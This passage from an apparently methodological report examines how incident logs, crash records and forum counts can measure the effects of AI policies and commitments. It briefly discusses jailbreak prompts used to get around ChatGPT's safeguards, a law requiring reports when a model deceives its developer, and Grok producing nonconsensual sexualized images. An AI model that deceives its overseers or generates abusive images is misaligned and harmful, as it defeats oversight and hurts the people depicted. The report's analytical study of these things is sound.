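The Declaration may also have increased the number of reports directly. In the rank-based analysis, the level coefficient was positive in all 11 countries and significant in nine under the bootstrap. Islam and Heiny treat it as an intercept adjustment that usually has no direct meaning. That is right if they measured time from the start of the series, because a slower rise then tends to make the coefficient positive. But they mention centering the time variable, and if they centered it on 2008, the coefficient means that reports jumped when the Declaration appeared. In Turkey the slope change was almost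 zero, so the coefficient is a rise in level either way. Islam and Heiny interpret this rise as a modest increase in trafficking, but Turkey hosted the summit, and local news about a declaration on organ trafficking would also have raised the count.

All 11 countries were participants, so neither of these two papers has an outside comparison. *Assessing the Potential Impact of the Declaration of Istanbul 2008* compared participating countries with others, and it gives the Declaration some support. Reporting of "transplant tourism" declined more in participating countries, and reporting of "kidney sale" and "kidney trade" rose less there. Sellers moving to countries with less scrutiny could also explain the second difference. The two groups also probably differed before the Declaration. *Organ trafficking and transplant tourism* (2013) names India, Pakistan, Egypt, the Philippines and Colombia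 among the main sources of organs by 2005, and all five are in the sample of 11 participants. Running the same searches for an unrelated crime, such as car theft, would be a useful check on whether web reporting in general slowed after 2008.

Islam and Heiny acknowledge that their simulations assumed straight trends and equal variance, that their bootstrap intervals assume symmetrically distributed estimates, and that their study does not account for outside influences on the outcome. They add that the design handles such influences by modeling the earlier trend. That works only if the influences continue unchanged, which is in doubt here.

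### Transplant records from the Philippines and Israel

The Philippines and Israel have figures for part of the trade that do not depend on the web. Padilla, Danovitch and Lavee (2013), in *Impact of legal measures prevent transplant tourism*, report that the number of foreigners receiving transplants in the Philippines fell from 531 in 2007 to two in 2011. The number of Israelis who went abroad for a kidney fell from a peak of 155 in 2006 to 35 in 2011.

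The web data showed a much smaller change. Islam and Heiny estimated the slope change for the Philippines at −0.09 by least squares and −0.11 by the robust method, so annual growth in reports slowed by roughly ten percentage points while transplants to foreigners fell by more than 99 percent. The web count covers more than foreign recipients, and sales between Filipinos continued, so the count would not necessarily have collapsed too. But the search results alone would not have revealed how far transplants to foreigners had fallen.

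Even with good records, it is hard to say how much of this the Declaration achieved. Padilla and colleagues credit legislation in both countries that the Declaration influenced. But Associated Press reported in *Foreigners to be banned from kidney transplants in Philippines* (2008) that Philippine health officials announced a permanent ban on kidney transplants for foreigners the day before the summit opened. A temporary ban was already in place. A draft of the Declaration had circulated before the summit and may have contributed to the permanent ban, but an annual series cannot separate the effects of the two. In Israel, the peak came two years before the Declaration.

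### What carries over to AI commitments

Using media reports to evaluate an AI commitment would raise many of the same problems, including publicity from the summit and reporting that would level off even without the commitment. The analyst should write down in advance whether a successful commitment would raise or lower the count, and over what period, so that a rise cannot be reinterpreted afterward as evidence of greater awareness.

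The AI Incident Database is a better source than search results because it records incidents rather than web pages and dates them precisely enough for a monthly series. The companies that signed the White House and Seoul commitments are known, so an analyst can check what each one did and when, instead of treating attendance at a meeting as the intervention.

Organ transplants are easier to count than AI incidents because each one needs a surgeon and a hospital, which is why the Philippines could count its foreign recipients. Someone can use a chatbot to run a scam without involving any such institution, and outside automated driving there is rarely an independent public count of AI incidents to compare with the media reports.

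## How well AI incident logs track real events

The number of incidents that a log can be expected to gain in month t is a product of three quantities:

E(Yₜ) = Nₜ × hₜ × qₜ

An interrupted time series of logged incidents estimates the change in the product Nₜhₜqₜ, where Nₜ is the exposure, hₜ is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and qₜ is the probability that such an event is logged. In a log-linear model, the level change on the log scale is the sum of the log-scale level changes in Nₜ, hₜ and qₜ. People who ask whether a safety commitment worked usually want to know only about the change in hₜ.

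A policy can change the number of logged incidents in three ways. Character.AI's ban on open-ended conversations for minors lowers exposure, a better-trained model lowers harm per use, and a promise to disclose failures raises the probability of reporting. If a commitment cuts harm per use by 20 percent and raises the probability of reporting from 8 to 10 percent while exposure stays constant, the logged count does not change.

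The probability that an incident gets reported could change substantially. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that neither the AI Incident Database nor AIAAIC offers an incentive to submit incidents. The companies that know most about their systems' failures also have reasons not to disclose them. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, by AI Incident Database founder McGregor (2026), explains that a company's written record of harms can become evidence against it in a lawsuit. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from the database and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the other 95 percent. If a commitment to openness raised the number of internally detected incidents in the log from 5 to 25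 for every 95 found by outsiders, the log would grow by 20 percent without any increase in harm.

### The AI Incident Database and California's collision reports

Abraham and colleagues compared the monthly number of autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database with the number of collisions that companies reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Companies must report collisions to the DMV within ten days or face penalties. The DMV record reached 22 collisions in one month, while the database never had more than four incidents in a month. Over 85 months, the correlation between the two series was 0.123. (The paper dates the overlap from January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months.) At that correlation, a straight-line relationship between the series would account for 1.5 percent of the variation in either one. Slow reporting does not explain the mismatch,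 because shifting the database series by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which is still not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues also tested whether the two series would lead to the same diagnosis. They sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to how high the count was for that series and whether it was rising. The phases matched in 15.3 percent of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa puts this on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

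κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

This figure slightly understates how well the log tracks the DMV series. The log had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and the sorting rule labels every such month "no evidenced occurrence". The DMV series never enters that phase, so the two could not agree in those 46 months. In the other 39, they agreed a third of the time, compared with roughly a fifth expected by chance.

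The correlation has a ceiling as well. Suppose collisions average m = 9 a month with a variance of V = 25, and each one has the same independent chance, p = 0.07, of entering the log. Such a log would be a fair sample, but its correlation with the true count would be

r = √[pV / (pV + (1 − p)m)] = 0.42

because luck largely determines whether a month has no entries, one or two. The observed 0.123 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.33, ignoring autocorrelation. So the real log seems to do worse than this idealized one, but its small size alone would keep the correlation far below 1.

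The two series also cover different events. The log's 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents include one about the navigation app Waze during a wildfire and another about claims that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Neither is a collision involving a company testing driverless cars in California. Restricting the log to such collisions would make the comparison fairer but leave even more months with no incidents.

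Abraham and colleagues ran an algorithm that searches a series for dates when its average changes. It found five such dates in the mandatory DMV record and three in the AI Incident Database, and only two dates coincided. One of the shifts missing from the database probably reflects the Cruise suspension. This is the most worrying result for an interrupted time series, because an analyst could find no change in the database after a policy that changed the number of collisions. For driving policies, the DMV record is the better outcome measure.

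### Adjusting for exposure and attention

Dividing by exposure would remove Nₜ from the product, if exposure could be measured. For driverless cars, Abraham and colleagues used the miles that companies reported to the California DMV between December 2020 and November 2024. The log has 39 incidents from that period, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month, while the raw count stayed nearly flat. They take this as a sign that growth in driving, rather than in danger, explains the count. The evidence is weak because the decline has a p-value of 0.27, even though it adds up to 1.1 per million miles over four years, about two-thirds of the average rate. The incidents also come from several jurisdictions, while the miles were all driven in California.

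Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make. As a substitute, Abraham and colleagues added up the stars that eight deepfake tools had received on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and star projects they like. Each star lost half its weight every 24 months. A star shows only that a programmer noticed a tool, and people who make harmful deepfakes with a commercial app may never visit GitHub. The researchers also rescaled the index to run from 10 to 100. If the index's lowest and highest values set those limits, the rescaling makes its total growth tenfold regardless of how much the star count grew. That would distort a count model that uses the index as its offset, because the offset depends on proportional growth.

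The choice of denominator can change the conclusion. From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period that Abraham and colleagues identified. But the index used as the denominator had also grown, so the adjusted risk was close to its historical average. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the danger had subsided or the denominator had just grown faster than the incidents.

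They measured media attention by the number of Google searches for "deepfake", relative to its peak. A rise of one standard deviation was associated with 1.88 times as many incidents, but the p-value was 0.121, and the standard error implies a 95 percent interval from 0.85 to 4.2. If searches fell by one standard deviation after a commitment, the central estimate implies 47 percent fewer logged incidents with no change in harm, but the interval allows anything from a 76 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. Adjusting for searches can also remove part of a real change, since a serious incident makes people search, as the spread of Taylor Swift deepfakes did in January 2024.

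Mengesha and colleagues take a less ambitious approach. Their framework asks only for the direction of change between two periods. The analyst first writes a precise question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what time. The analyst then estimates total harm and exposure for each period, using direct measurements if they exist, combinations of partial sources if they don't, and expert judgment after that. If even experts cannot agree within a factor of 100, the answer is "unclassifiable". Otherwise the two trends give one of four labels:

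| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

Their main example is chatbots and self-harm in the United States. They estimate that conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Exposure tripled while the share of conversations that were harmful fell from 60 to 33 percent, and they label this "mitigating" even though total harm grew.

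The same estimates give a rough value for the third quantity, the probability of reporting. The AI Incident Database has two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, or about 0.8 and 3 entries per million harmful conversations, a 3.6-fold increase. The increase is 1.8-fold if we count only entries about individual people, which rose from two to six. Matching entries grew sixfold overall while estimated harm grew by two-thirds, so most of the growth in entries came from increased reporting.

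These numbers are uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues had to assume other chatbots resemble ChatGPT, and they took the share of harmful replies from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations, so the totals are probably too high. When they allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2 in harm and 1.5 in exposure, their classifier gave a weight of only 59 percent to "mitigating", 32 percent to "unclassifiable" and 10 percent to "escalating". It labeled deepfake scams and cyberattacks "unclassifiable".

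The framework helps show what a log's growth consists of, but it can't replace an interrupted time series. Two yearly totals don't show the earlier trend, so a change of label after a policy has the same weakness as a comparison of before-and-after averages. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that a spike that reversed within a period would go unnoticed, and that the available data would be hard to match to a policy's dates.

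### Reporting delay

Even when exposure and attention are constant, a log's counts for the most recent months are too low because some incidents have not been reported yet. For autonomous vehicles, Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between incident and report. The log-normal curve they fitted has a median of about 17 days, so a typical report arrives within weeks and a minority arrive very late. For deepfake incidents since 2021, the median delay was 1 day and the mean was 17 days, and 97.7 percent of incidents were reported within four months. Before 2019, some deepfake incidents were not reported for years.

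The one-day median presumably measures how quickly the press published, because the AI Incident Database's editors take much longer to add entries. They added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. According to Atherton's list, 88 of these happened before May 2026, including 19 before May 2025. Another 56 happened between May and July, and four have no date.

Suppose an analyst downloads the 24-month example just after month 24. The last three months will eventually have 27, 25 and 28 incidents, but the log has only 24, 18 and 11 so far. The slope of the later line drops from 1 to 0.05, so a rising trend looks flat. The estimated slope change is −0.95, with a p-value of about 0.01. The level change is +2.96, because tilting the end of the line down lifts its beginning. By month 24 the commitment appears to be preventing 7.5 incidents a month. Over the whole year it appears to have prevented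 27, the same number that are still missing from the log. An analyst could easily mistake this for a real effect, because a commitment that companies adopt gradually would also show its benefit late in the year.

The standard correction, which epidemiologists call nowcasting, divides each recent count by the share of incidents that should have arrived by then:

corrected count = count so far / F(a)

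F(a) is the share of incidents that are logged within a months. In the example the true shares are 0.89, 0.72 and 0.39, and dividing the logged counts by them restores the true counts of 27, 25 and 28. In practice the analyst has to estimate the shares from older incidents, and the corrected count for the newest month is very sensitive to the estimate. If the analyst estimates that month's share at 0.30 instead of 0.39, the corrected count is 37 and the slope change is +0.33, while an estimate of 0.50 gives a count of 22 and a slope change of −0.23.

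The correction also magnifies chance variation. Each reported incident from month 24 now counts as about 2.5 incidents. If counts follow a Poisson distribution, the corrected count has a standard deviation of 8.4, compared with 5.3 for a complete month. The noisiest point in the series is therefore the last one, where leverage on the fitted line is highest. Abraham and colleagues multiplied their newest deepfake count by up to five, so a single extra report could add five incidents. A factor that large is hard to reconcile with a median delay of one day, since at least half of the incidents in a finished month should already have been reported.

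Reporting delays also change over time. The recent incidents in a log were all reported quickly, because slower reports haven't arrived yet, so an analyst who relies on recent data will tend to overestimate how complete the log is. A policy can also change the delay. If a commitment made companies disclose incidents within two weeks, the share of incidents reported by a given time would increase, and correcting the later counts with the earlier, lower share would create a false rise.

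Leaving out the incomplete months is simpler. Without months 22 to 24, the example gives a level change of +0.5 and a slope change of −0.18, neither close to significant. The standard error for the slope change is about 30 percent larger than with the complete series. The analyst should choose how many months to drop in advance. Abraham and colleagues treated the last four months as incomplete for deepfakes and the last six for autonomous vehicles, and the delay between a report's publication and its entry in the log would justify a longer wait. With only a year of follow-up, dropping six months leaves only six, so it is better to postpone the analysis.

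Another option is to count, for every month in the series, only the incidents that editors added within a fixed time after the event, such as three months. Older and newer months then have the same amount of time to accumulate incidents. This excludes incidents added later, and the analyst still has to assume that editors worked at the same speed throughout.

### Editorial batches

Some late entries are added together because an editor searched for them. Atherton attributes the May to July 2026 additions to recent news, older reporting, follow-ups to earlier research and deliberate searches for incidents that had accumulated. The clearest example is the search of the Kosovo press, which added 15 entries. One of these incidents dates from August 2025, two from November, three from December, one from April 2026 and eight from May.

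The eight Kosovo entries from May 2026 make up more than a quarter of the batch's 28 incidents for that month, which is when platforms had to start removing intimate images under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. If an analyst counted all incidents, used a year of earlier data and treated June as the first month after the interruption, these eight would lower the estimated level change by 2.7. Counting only incidents that involve intimate images would exclude the Kosovo entries. A three-month limit on delay would remove the six from 2025 but keep the eight from May, so it would not reduce this distortion.

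The same batch has 11 entries about robotaxis, eight of them about events between February 2025 and April 2026. One is a collision in a San Francisco bike lane in February 2025, the last month of the series that Abraham and colleagues analyzed. It entered the database at least 14 months later. In a series that averages 0.59 incidents a month, a few late additions like this can change the trend.

Atherton also had to cut the batch off at some point, so several incidents with AI agents near the end of July 2026 went into the next batch. This batch contains 28 incidents for May, 13 for June and 15 for July, but because of the cutoff, those counts are not evidence of a decline.

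Incident dates can be approximate. Of the 144 dated entries in the batch, 18 are dated the first of a month, including two on 1 January 2020, whereas chance would give about five. Some of these dates are probably placeholders for an unknown day or month. A wrong day within the right month doesn't affect a monthly series, but assigning every incident with an unknown month to January would create a false spike each year. Sidhu and colleagues describe a proposal to mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, which would let analysts check how much a result depends on the uncertain dates.

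Repeated coverage can also inflate the counts in automatically collected logs. For the self-harm question, Mengesha and colleagues found eight matching entries in the OECD's monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after they removed duplicates and general stories about the risk, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that stable biases cancel when an analyst compares two periods, if the method of measurement stays fixed. The AI Incident Database doesn't meet that condition, since McGregor writes that it still constantly refines its criteria and processes for accepting incidents. A record of which searches the editors made, and when, would help analysts far more than a better model of the errors, because analysts could leave out incidents found through a special search or repeat that search for the whole period.

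### When the reporting rules change

A legal duty to report makes a record more complete, but regulators revise those duties. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required certain companies since 2021 to report crashes involving automated driving or partial driver assistance. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency amended the rules in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025 and changed the counts in several ways:

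| Change | Likely effect on the monthly series |
|---|---|
| A $1,000 damage threshold for some minor crashes of automated vehicles | Fewer reportable crashes |
| Usually one report per crash, even if several companies were involved | Fewer reports of the same number of crashes |
| Public charts classify crashes by the system in use, not the system installed | Some crashes move between the automated-driving and driver-assistance series |

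The threshold does not apply if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. The law firm Sidley's summary, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the example of another car hitting an automated vehicle and causing less than $1,000 of damage, with no injury or other serious consequence. Companies had to report such a crash before the amendment but not after it.

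If a robotaxi company used to report 20 crashes a month and five of them fell below the new reporting threshold, its count would drop by 25 percent in the summer of 2025 with no change in safety. A safety policy that began at about the same time would appear to have caused the drop. The new threshold affects a large part of the record. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies will report about 5,425 automated-driving crashes a year, including 2,615 in the less severe category that contains the threshold.

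NHTSA is aware of the problem. In the same document, it declines to change the rule that covers crashes up to 30 seconds after the system was last in use, partly because a change could make trends hard to compare. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning tool for finding defects, not as a basis for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and does not collect mileage. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) likewise concludes that the crash counts alone cannot support safety comparisons.

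Even when reporting is mandatory, some incidents go unreported. NHTSA warns that carmakers whose vehicles transmit detailed data learn about more crashes than those that rely on customer reports. If a manufacturer adds data transmission through a software update, its reported crashes can rise because it learns about crashes it would previously have missed.

An analyst can reduce the June 2025 break in the series by merging reports of the same crash and keeping only the crash types that every version of the order covers, such as crashes with a death or an air bag deployment. This leaves fewer crashes to analyze, which lowers statistical power. The analyst can also model the amendment as a separate level change, but this works only if the policy under study began on a clearly different date.

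A new AI law may impose safety requirements and a reporting duty on the same day, making their effects hard to separate. The safety requirements can lower the number of harmful events while the reporting duty raises the share that becomes known. Official reports start only when the law does, so they provide no earlier data for comparison, and press coverage of them can raise the counts in public logs. The law's definition of an incident also affects the count. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, California's SB 53 can require a report when a model deceives its developer in a way that substantially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been harmed. Comparing those reports with an earlier series of actual harms would show a rise on the day the law began.

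## Before-and-after studies of AI policies

Several researchers have compared AI harms before and after a law, platform rule or company decision. No one appears to have published a segmented regression of AI harms around a voluntary safety commitment, and the closest studies of laws and platform rules use other designs. The largest set of estimates comes from Abraham and colleagues, who used the AI Incident Database to test 39 events, 17 for autonomous vehicles and 22 for deepfakes.

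### Thirty-nine events

The autonomous-vehicle analysis covered 17 events: three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three deployment milestones. It used a t-test to compare the average monthly incident count, in standard deviations, over the six months before each event with the average over the six months after. No change was significant after the p-values were corrected for the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The researchers had expected nine of the events to raise risk and eight to lower it, but only six of the 17 estimates went in the expected direction.

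Abraham and colleagues think companies react to accidents so fast that the six months after an event contain both the shock and the response. For example, Uber stopped testing within nine days of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The crash and the suspension happened in the same month, so they have the same "before" and "after" periods and therefore the same estimate, −0.68σ.

For deepfakes, they used three months on each side and a different outcome, which measures how far the count was above or below what a model expected from the date, the availability of deepfake tools and media attention. These are the results they selected for publication:

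| Event | Date | Change in adjusted risk | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas law on election deepfakes | September 2019 | −0.54σ | 0.305 |
| Facebook's deepfake detection challenge | December 2019 | +1.77σ | 0.006 |
| California's deepfake laws | January 2020 | +1.09σ | 0.146 |
| TikTok policy update | August 2020 | −1.78σ | 0.002 |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | +0.44σ | 0.288 |
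| EU AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | +0.29σ | 0.068 |

The 22 events also included the White House voluntary commitments of July 2023, but the result for them is not among those published. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first AI safety summit, came within three days of a US executive order on AI and a G7 code of conduct, so its estimate cannot separate the effects of the three.

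Abraham and colleagues conclude that rules can reduce deepfake harm when they act on a platform that controls distribution, and that laws and declarations fail because they don't reach anonymous users. They warn that the comparisons show only associations in time, since nobody assigned the policies at random and the periods compared may overlap with other events or a longer trend.

Their other results don't fit that conclusion well. They grouped the deepfake events into four waves and compared the six months before each wave with the six months after. Risk rose by 1.00σ (corrected p = 0.007) after the first wave, in January 2020, which included early platform bans. After the fourth, in March 2024, when platforms labeled AI content, the change was a negligible −0.16σ (p = 0.378). The case for platform rules therefore depends heavily on the TikTok result. Of the two significant single events,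 they attribute the fall after TikTok's update to the policy, but the rise after Facebook's challenge to people discovering more deepfakes.

### What a comparison of averages misses

A t-test comparing average incident counts before and after a commitment can't separate its effect from an existing trend. In the 24-month example, the monthly count averages 12.5 in months 7 to 12 and 18.5 in months 13 to 18. The difference of 6 incidents a month is statistically significant (t = 4.3, p = 0.002), even though the commitment had no effect.

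Drift of this kind matters little for the autonomous-vehicle series, which is nearly flat but has too little data. It averages about 0.6 incidents a month, with a standard deviation of about 0.87. Even an event that ended these incidents completely would typically give a t-statistic of about 1.7. A test comparing the six months before an event with the six months after needs 2.23 to reach the 5 percent level, before any correction for multiple tests. The 17 null results were therefore almost guaranteed, and they are not evidence that regulation or company decisions made no difference.

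The deepfake outcome already has a trend removed, which gets rid of most of the false rise. But Abraham and colleagues fitted a single curved trend to the whole series, from March 2017 to September 2025, so the expected count for autumn 2020 depends partly on incidents from 2025. The trend would also absorb some of any lasting policy effect. Suppose the commitment in the 24-month example prevents five incidents a month. If an analyst subtracts one straight line fitted to all 24 months before comparing averages, the estimated benefit is 4.1 incidents a month with three-month windows and 3.1 with six-month windows. Segmented regression avoids this by giving the policy its own terms in the same model as the trend.

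### The TikTok result

TikTok's update has the smallest p-value in the table, but that value is based on very few incidents. The database averaged 0.2 deepfake incidents a month up to June 2020 and 0.3 a month afterward. At those rates, the three months before the update and the three months after it would each contain about one incident. Even three incidents before and none after would be weak evidence, because three incidents placed at random across those six months would all fall on the same side of the update a quarter of the time.

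So few incidents can give a p-value of 0.002 because sparse counts can easily stay nearly constant from month to month. A t-test comparing three months with three has four degrees of freedom, so this p-value requires a t-statistic of at least 7. For a change of 1.78σ, that means the monthly values within each window had a standard deviation of no more than about 0.3σ. If all three months in a window have the same count, such as zero, almost no scatter remains and the t-statistic can be very large. The result then looks precise, even though months with no incidents are expected at these rates.

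Months with no incidents also cause trouble in the outcome itself, which is

log(yₜ/Eₜ) − log(μₜ/Eₜ) = log(yₜ/μₜ)

where yₜ is the count, μₜ is the expected count and Eₜ is the exposure index. The exposure cancels, so it matters only through its effect on μₜ. When yₜ is zero, the logarithm does not exist. Analysts usually get around this by adding a small constant to every count, but Abraham and colleagues give no constant or other rule for these months. The choice can decide the result. If the constant is 1, a month with one incident is 0.7 log units above a month with none. If the constant is 0.01, the gap is 4.6.

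When Abraham and colleagues divided the series into five segments, the adjusted risk averaged −0.05σ up to June 2020 and −1.01σ from July 2020 to September 2021. But the number of incidents rose slightly between those segments, from 0.2 to 0.3 a month, so the adjusted risk presumably fell because the model's expected count rose. The break between the segments also came a month before TikTok's update. Abraham and colleagues labeled the later segment "COVID-era suppression", and the pandemic and the policy can't both explain the whole decline.

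TikTok also seems unlikely to have had this effect, because the outcome covers deepfake incidents everywhere, including fraud and political videos that never appeared on TikTok. A fairer test would compare the number of deepfakes on TikTok with the number on a similar platform whose rules stayed the same.

### The Cruise suspension

The suspension of Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 can serve as a test of the outcome data, because its effect on collisions is known. Abraham and colleagues separated California's 793 mandatory collision reports by company. Cruise reported six to eight collisions a month before the suspension and almost none after it. Their algorithm for finding shifts in the average found one in Cruise's series in the month of the suspension. In the combined series for all companies, the nearest shift was in August 2023, two months before the suspension.

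In the AI Incident Database, the estimated effect of the same suspension is a rise of 0.37σ, or about two extra incidents over six months. Abraham and colleagues attribute this to a surge in press coverage. The estimate is far from significant (corrected p = 0.705), but its sign is the opposite of what one would expect from taking hundreds of cars off the road.

The problem here is the outcome measure, not the t-test, which would give a t-statistic of about 6.5 if applied to a fall from seven collisions a month to none, with Poisson scatter. If the database picks up around 7 percent of collisions, Cruise's absence should have removed only about three incidents in half a year, and extra press attention could easily cancel that. An analyst who had only the incident log would have missed one of the clearest effects any AI regulator has achieved, even with a better error model.

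### X's limits on Grok

Outcomes have been counted directly for one platform rule. Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok on its social network, X, where users can publicly ask it to alter photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December 2025 and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, after Musk shared an altered picture of himself. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualized images of women. On 8 January 2026, X limited image creation to some paying users. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reported that X announced further limits on 14 January, aimed at images undressing real people.

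AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) compares samples from before and after the first limits. Around half of the images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire, but by 13–14 January the share had fallen below 10 percent. The drop came too early for the second set of limits to explain it. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) sampled 2 million public conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March. Grok produced sexualized images of real people without their consent in about 3 percent of the 50,041 image conversations they could analyze, and it kept doing so throughout the period.

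These percentages (50, 10 and 3) measure different things, so they should not be read as one falling series. An image of a consenting adult in a swimsuit could count as minimal attire, while Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which a user asked for an abusive image and Grok complied. They also could not retrieve images for 1,436 conversations, probably because users or X had deleted them. If all of these had been abusive, the share would be 5.7 percent instead of 3.

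The limits followed a spike, and a craze that multiplied Grok's output fourteenfold in days would probably have faded anyway. Still, the limits very likely reduced abuse on X. Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikini images after the second announcement, which is direct evidence that the product changed and doesn't depend on any trend. The effect on total abuse is less clear, because Grok's own app and website remained open, and AI Forensics found that people could use them to make far more explicit images than on X.

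A segmented regression would be feasible here. An analyst could apply one classifier to a random sample of Grok's public images from each day between November and March, then model the share that are abusive, allowing for separate changes on 8 and 14 January. Press-based logs would be little use, since they might record millions of images in a handful of entries. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and platform data for harms as common as sexual deepfakes.

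### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The most careful study of a law on an AI harm is Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026). They counted weekly posts on three forums from November 2024 to September 2025, including the 23 weeks after the US House passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025. MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, closed a week after the vote, so they treated the two events as one intervention.

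They used a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of comparison series. For each forum, they weighted its other pornographic sections so that the average tracked the deepfake section before the vote. The gap between the two after the vote is the estimated effect. To test it, they repeated the analysis with each comparison section in place of the deepfake section and ranked the results by how much worse the fit became after the vote. As with placebo dates, the number of comparisons limits how small the p-value can be.

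| Forum and section | Average weekly gap in posts | p-value | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 0.535 | 0.023 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 0.167 | 0.021 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Posting rose in the sections most clearly devoted to AI images, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure moved activity between sites instead of suppressing it. They call the 4chan result significant because its p-value of 0.100 is the smallest possible with ten sections, but that is above the usual 0.05 threshold. 4chan was also offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the vote.

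Displacement from MrDeepfakes probably accounts for only part of the increase. That site averaged 134 posts a week (48,734 in about seven years), while Website A alone gained 737 a week, though MrDeepfakes may have been much busier than its average by the end. The growth of AI image tools is another explanation. The comparison sections can't rule it out, because better tools increase posts of AI images without increasing other kinds of pornography. A deepfake section could therefore rise above its synthetic control without a new law. On Website A, the gap began to open in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the intervention back to 16 March, a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, the average gap hardly changed.

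The study also ended before the Act's main remedy, a duty on platforms to remove images on request, took effect in May 2026. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no evidence of takedowns on these forums. Their results are good evidence that the prospect of prosecution did not produce an immediate, visible drop on three forums that tolerate deepfakes. They don't show that the Act increased deepfakes, though some wording in the paper suggests it did, and they can't show whether the removal duty works.

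### A ChatGPT update and studies of other outcomes

In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) studied more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safeguards. The prompts came from online communities between December 2022 and December 2023. In June 2023, an OpenAI update to ChatGPT made such prompts harder to use. The number of prompts then fell, while a projection of the earlier growth kept rising, and Cebrian and colleagues treat the gap as an illustration of what regulation can achieve. But the projection rests on about six months of growth, and the paper gives no estimate of the effect or its uncertainty. The fall might also mean that interest had peaked or that people had moved to private channels. The count covers publicly shared prompts, not successful attacks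 or harm.

Other studies use a true interrupted time series, but for outcomes other than harm. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026) fits segmented regressions to activity on the Chinese social network Weibo for 90 days on each side of a new payment rule, and checks the main estimates against 19 placebo dates. Comments appeared to fall by 61.7 percent, but the placebo p-value was 0.20 because the number of comments had varied so widely before the rule. Without this kind of check, which few AI policy studies include, the fall would look decisive. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) uses a segmented Poisson regression, with the number of publications as exposure, to test whether regulations changed which regulated variables researchers report using in their models.

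*Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025) fits 350 regressions, one for each pairing of 175 headline features with two release dates. It deliberately does not correct for autocorrelation because there are so many models. Even if the tests were valid, running 350 of them at the 5 percent level would give 17 or 18 false positives for each coefficient, and uncorrected autocorrelation would add more.

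Checking incidents against a law's requirements can look like an evaluation of the law, even without a before-and-after comparison. Mumtaz and colleagues coded 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 against duties in the EU AI Act and found no evidence of the required monitoring in 77.1 percent of them. Many of those incidents happened before the Act existed. They also report that 87.5 percent of internally detected incidents complied at least partly with the monitoring duty, compared with 5.3 percent of the others. That difference is largely a result of their coding method, which used how an incident was detected as one of the criteria for compliance.

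### A design for the Seoul commitments

Anyone estimating the effect of the May 2024 Seoul commitments would have to make the following choices before looking at the incident counts.

The outcome should match the companies' promise to manage severe risks from their most advanced models. A suitable measure would be the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database in which a signatory's general-purpose model contributed to actual harm of a kind the safety frameworks cover, such as a serious cyberattack. People who cannot see the dates should classify the incidents. The series should use incident dates and include only entries that editors added within six months of the event. The OECD's monitor is a poor substitute. Its method changed in November 2024, and Cebrian and colleagues found that its monthly count climbed from about 20 in 2018 to a peak of 844 in early 2024. A trend fitted to that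 climb would run far above almost any later count, so the commitments would seem to have worked even if they had no effect.

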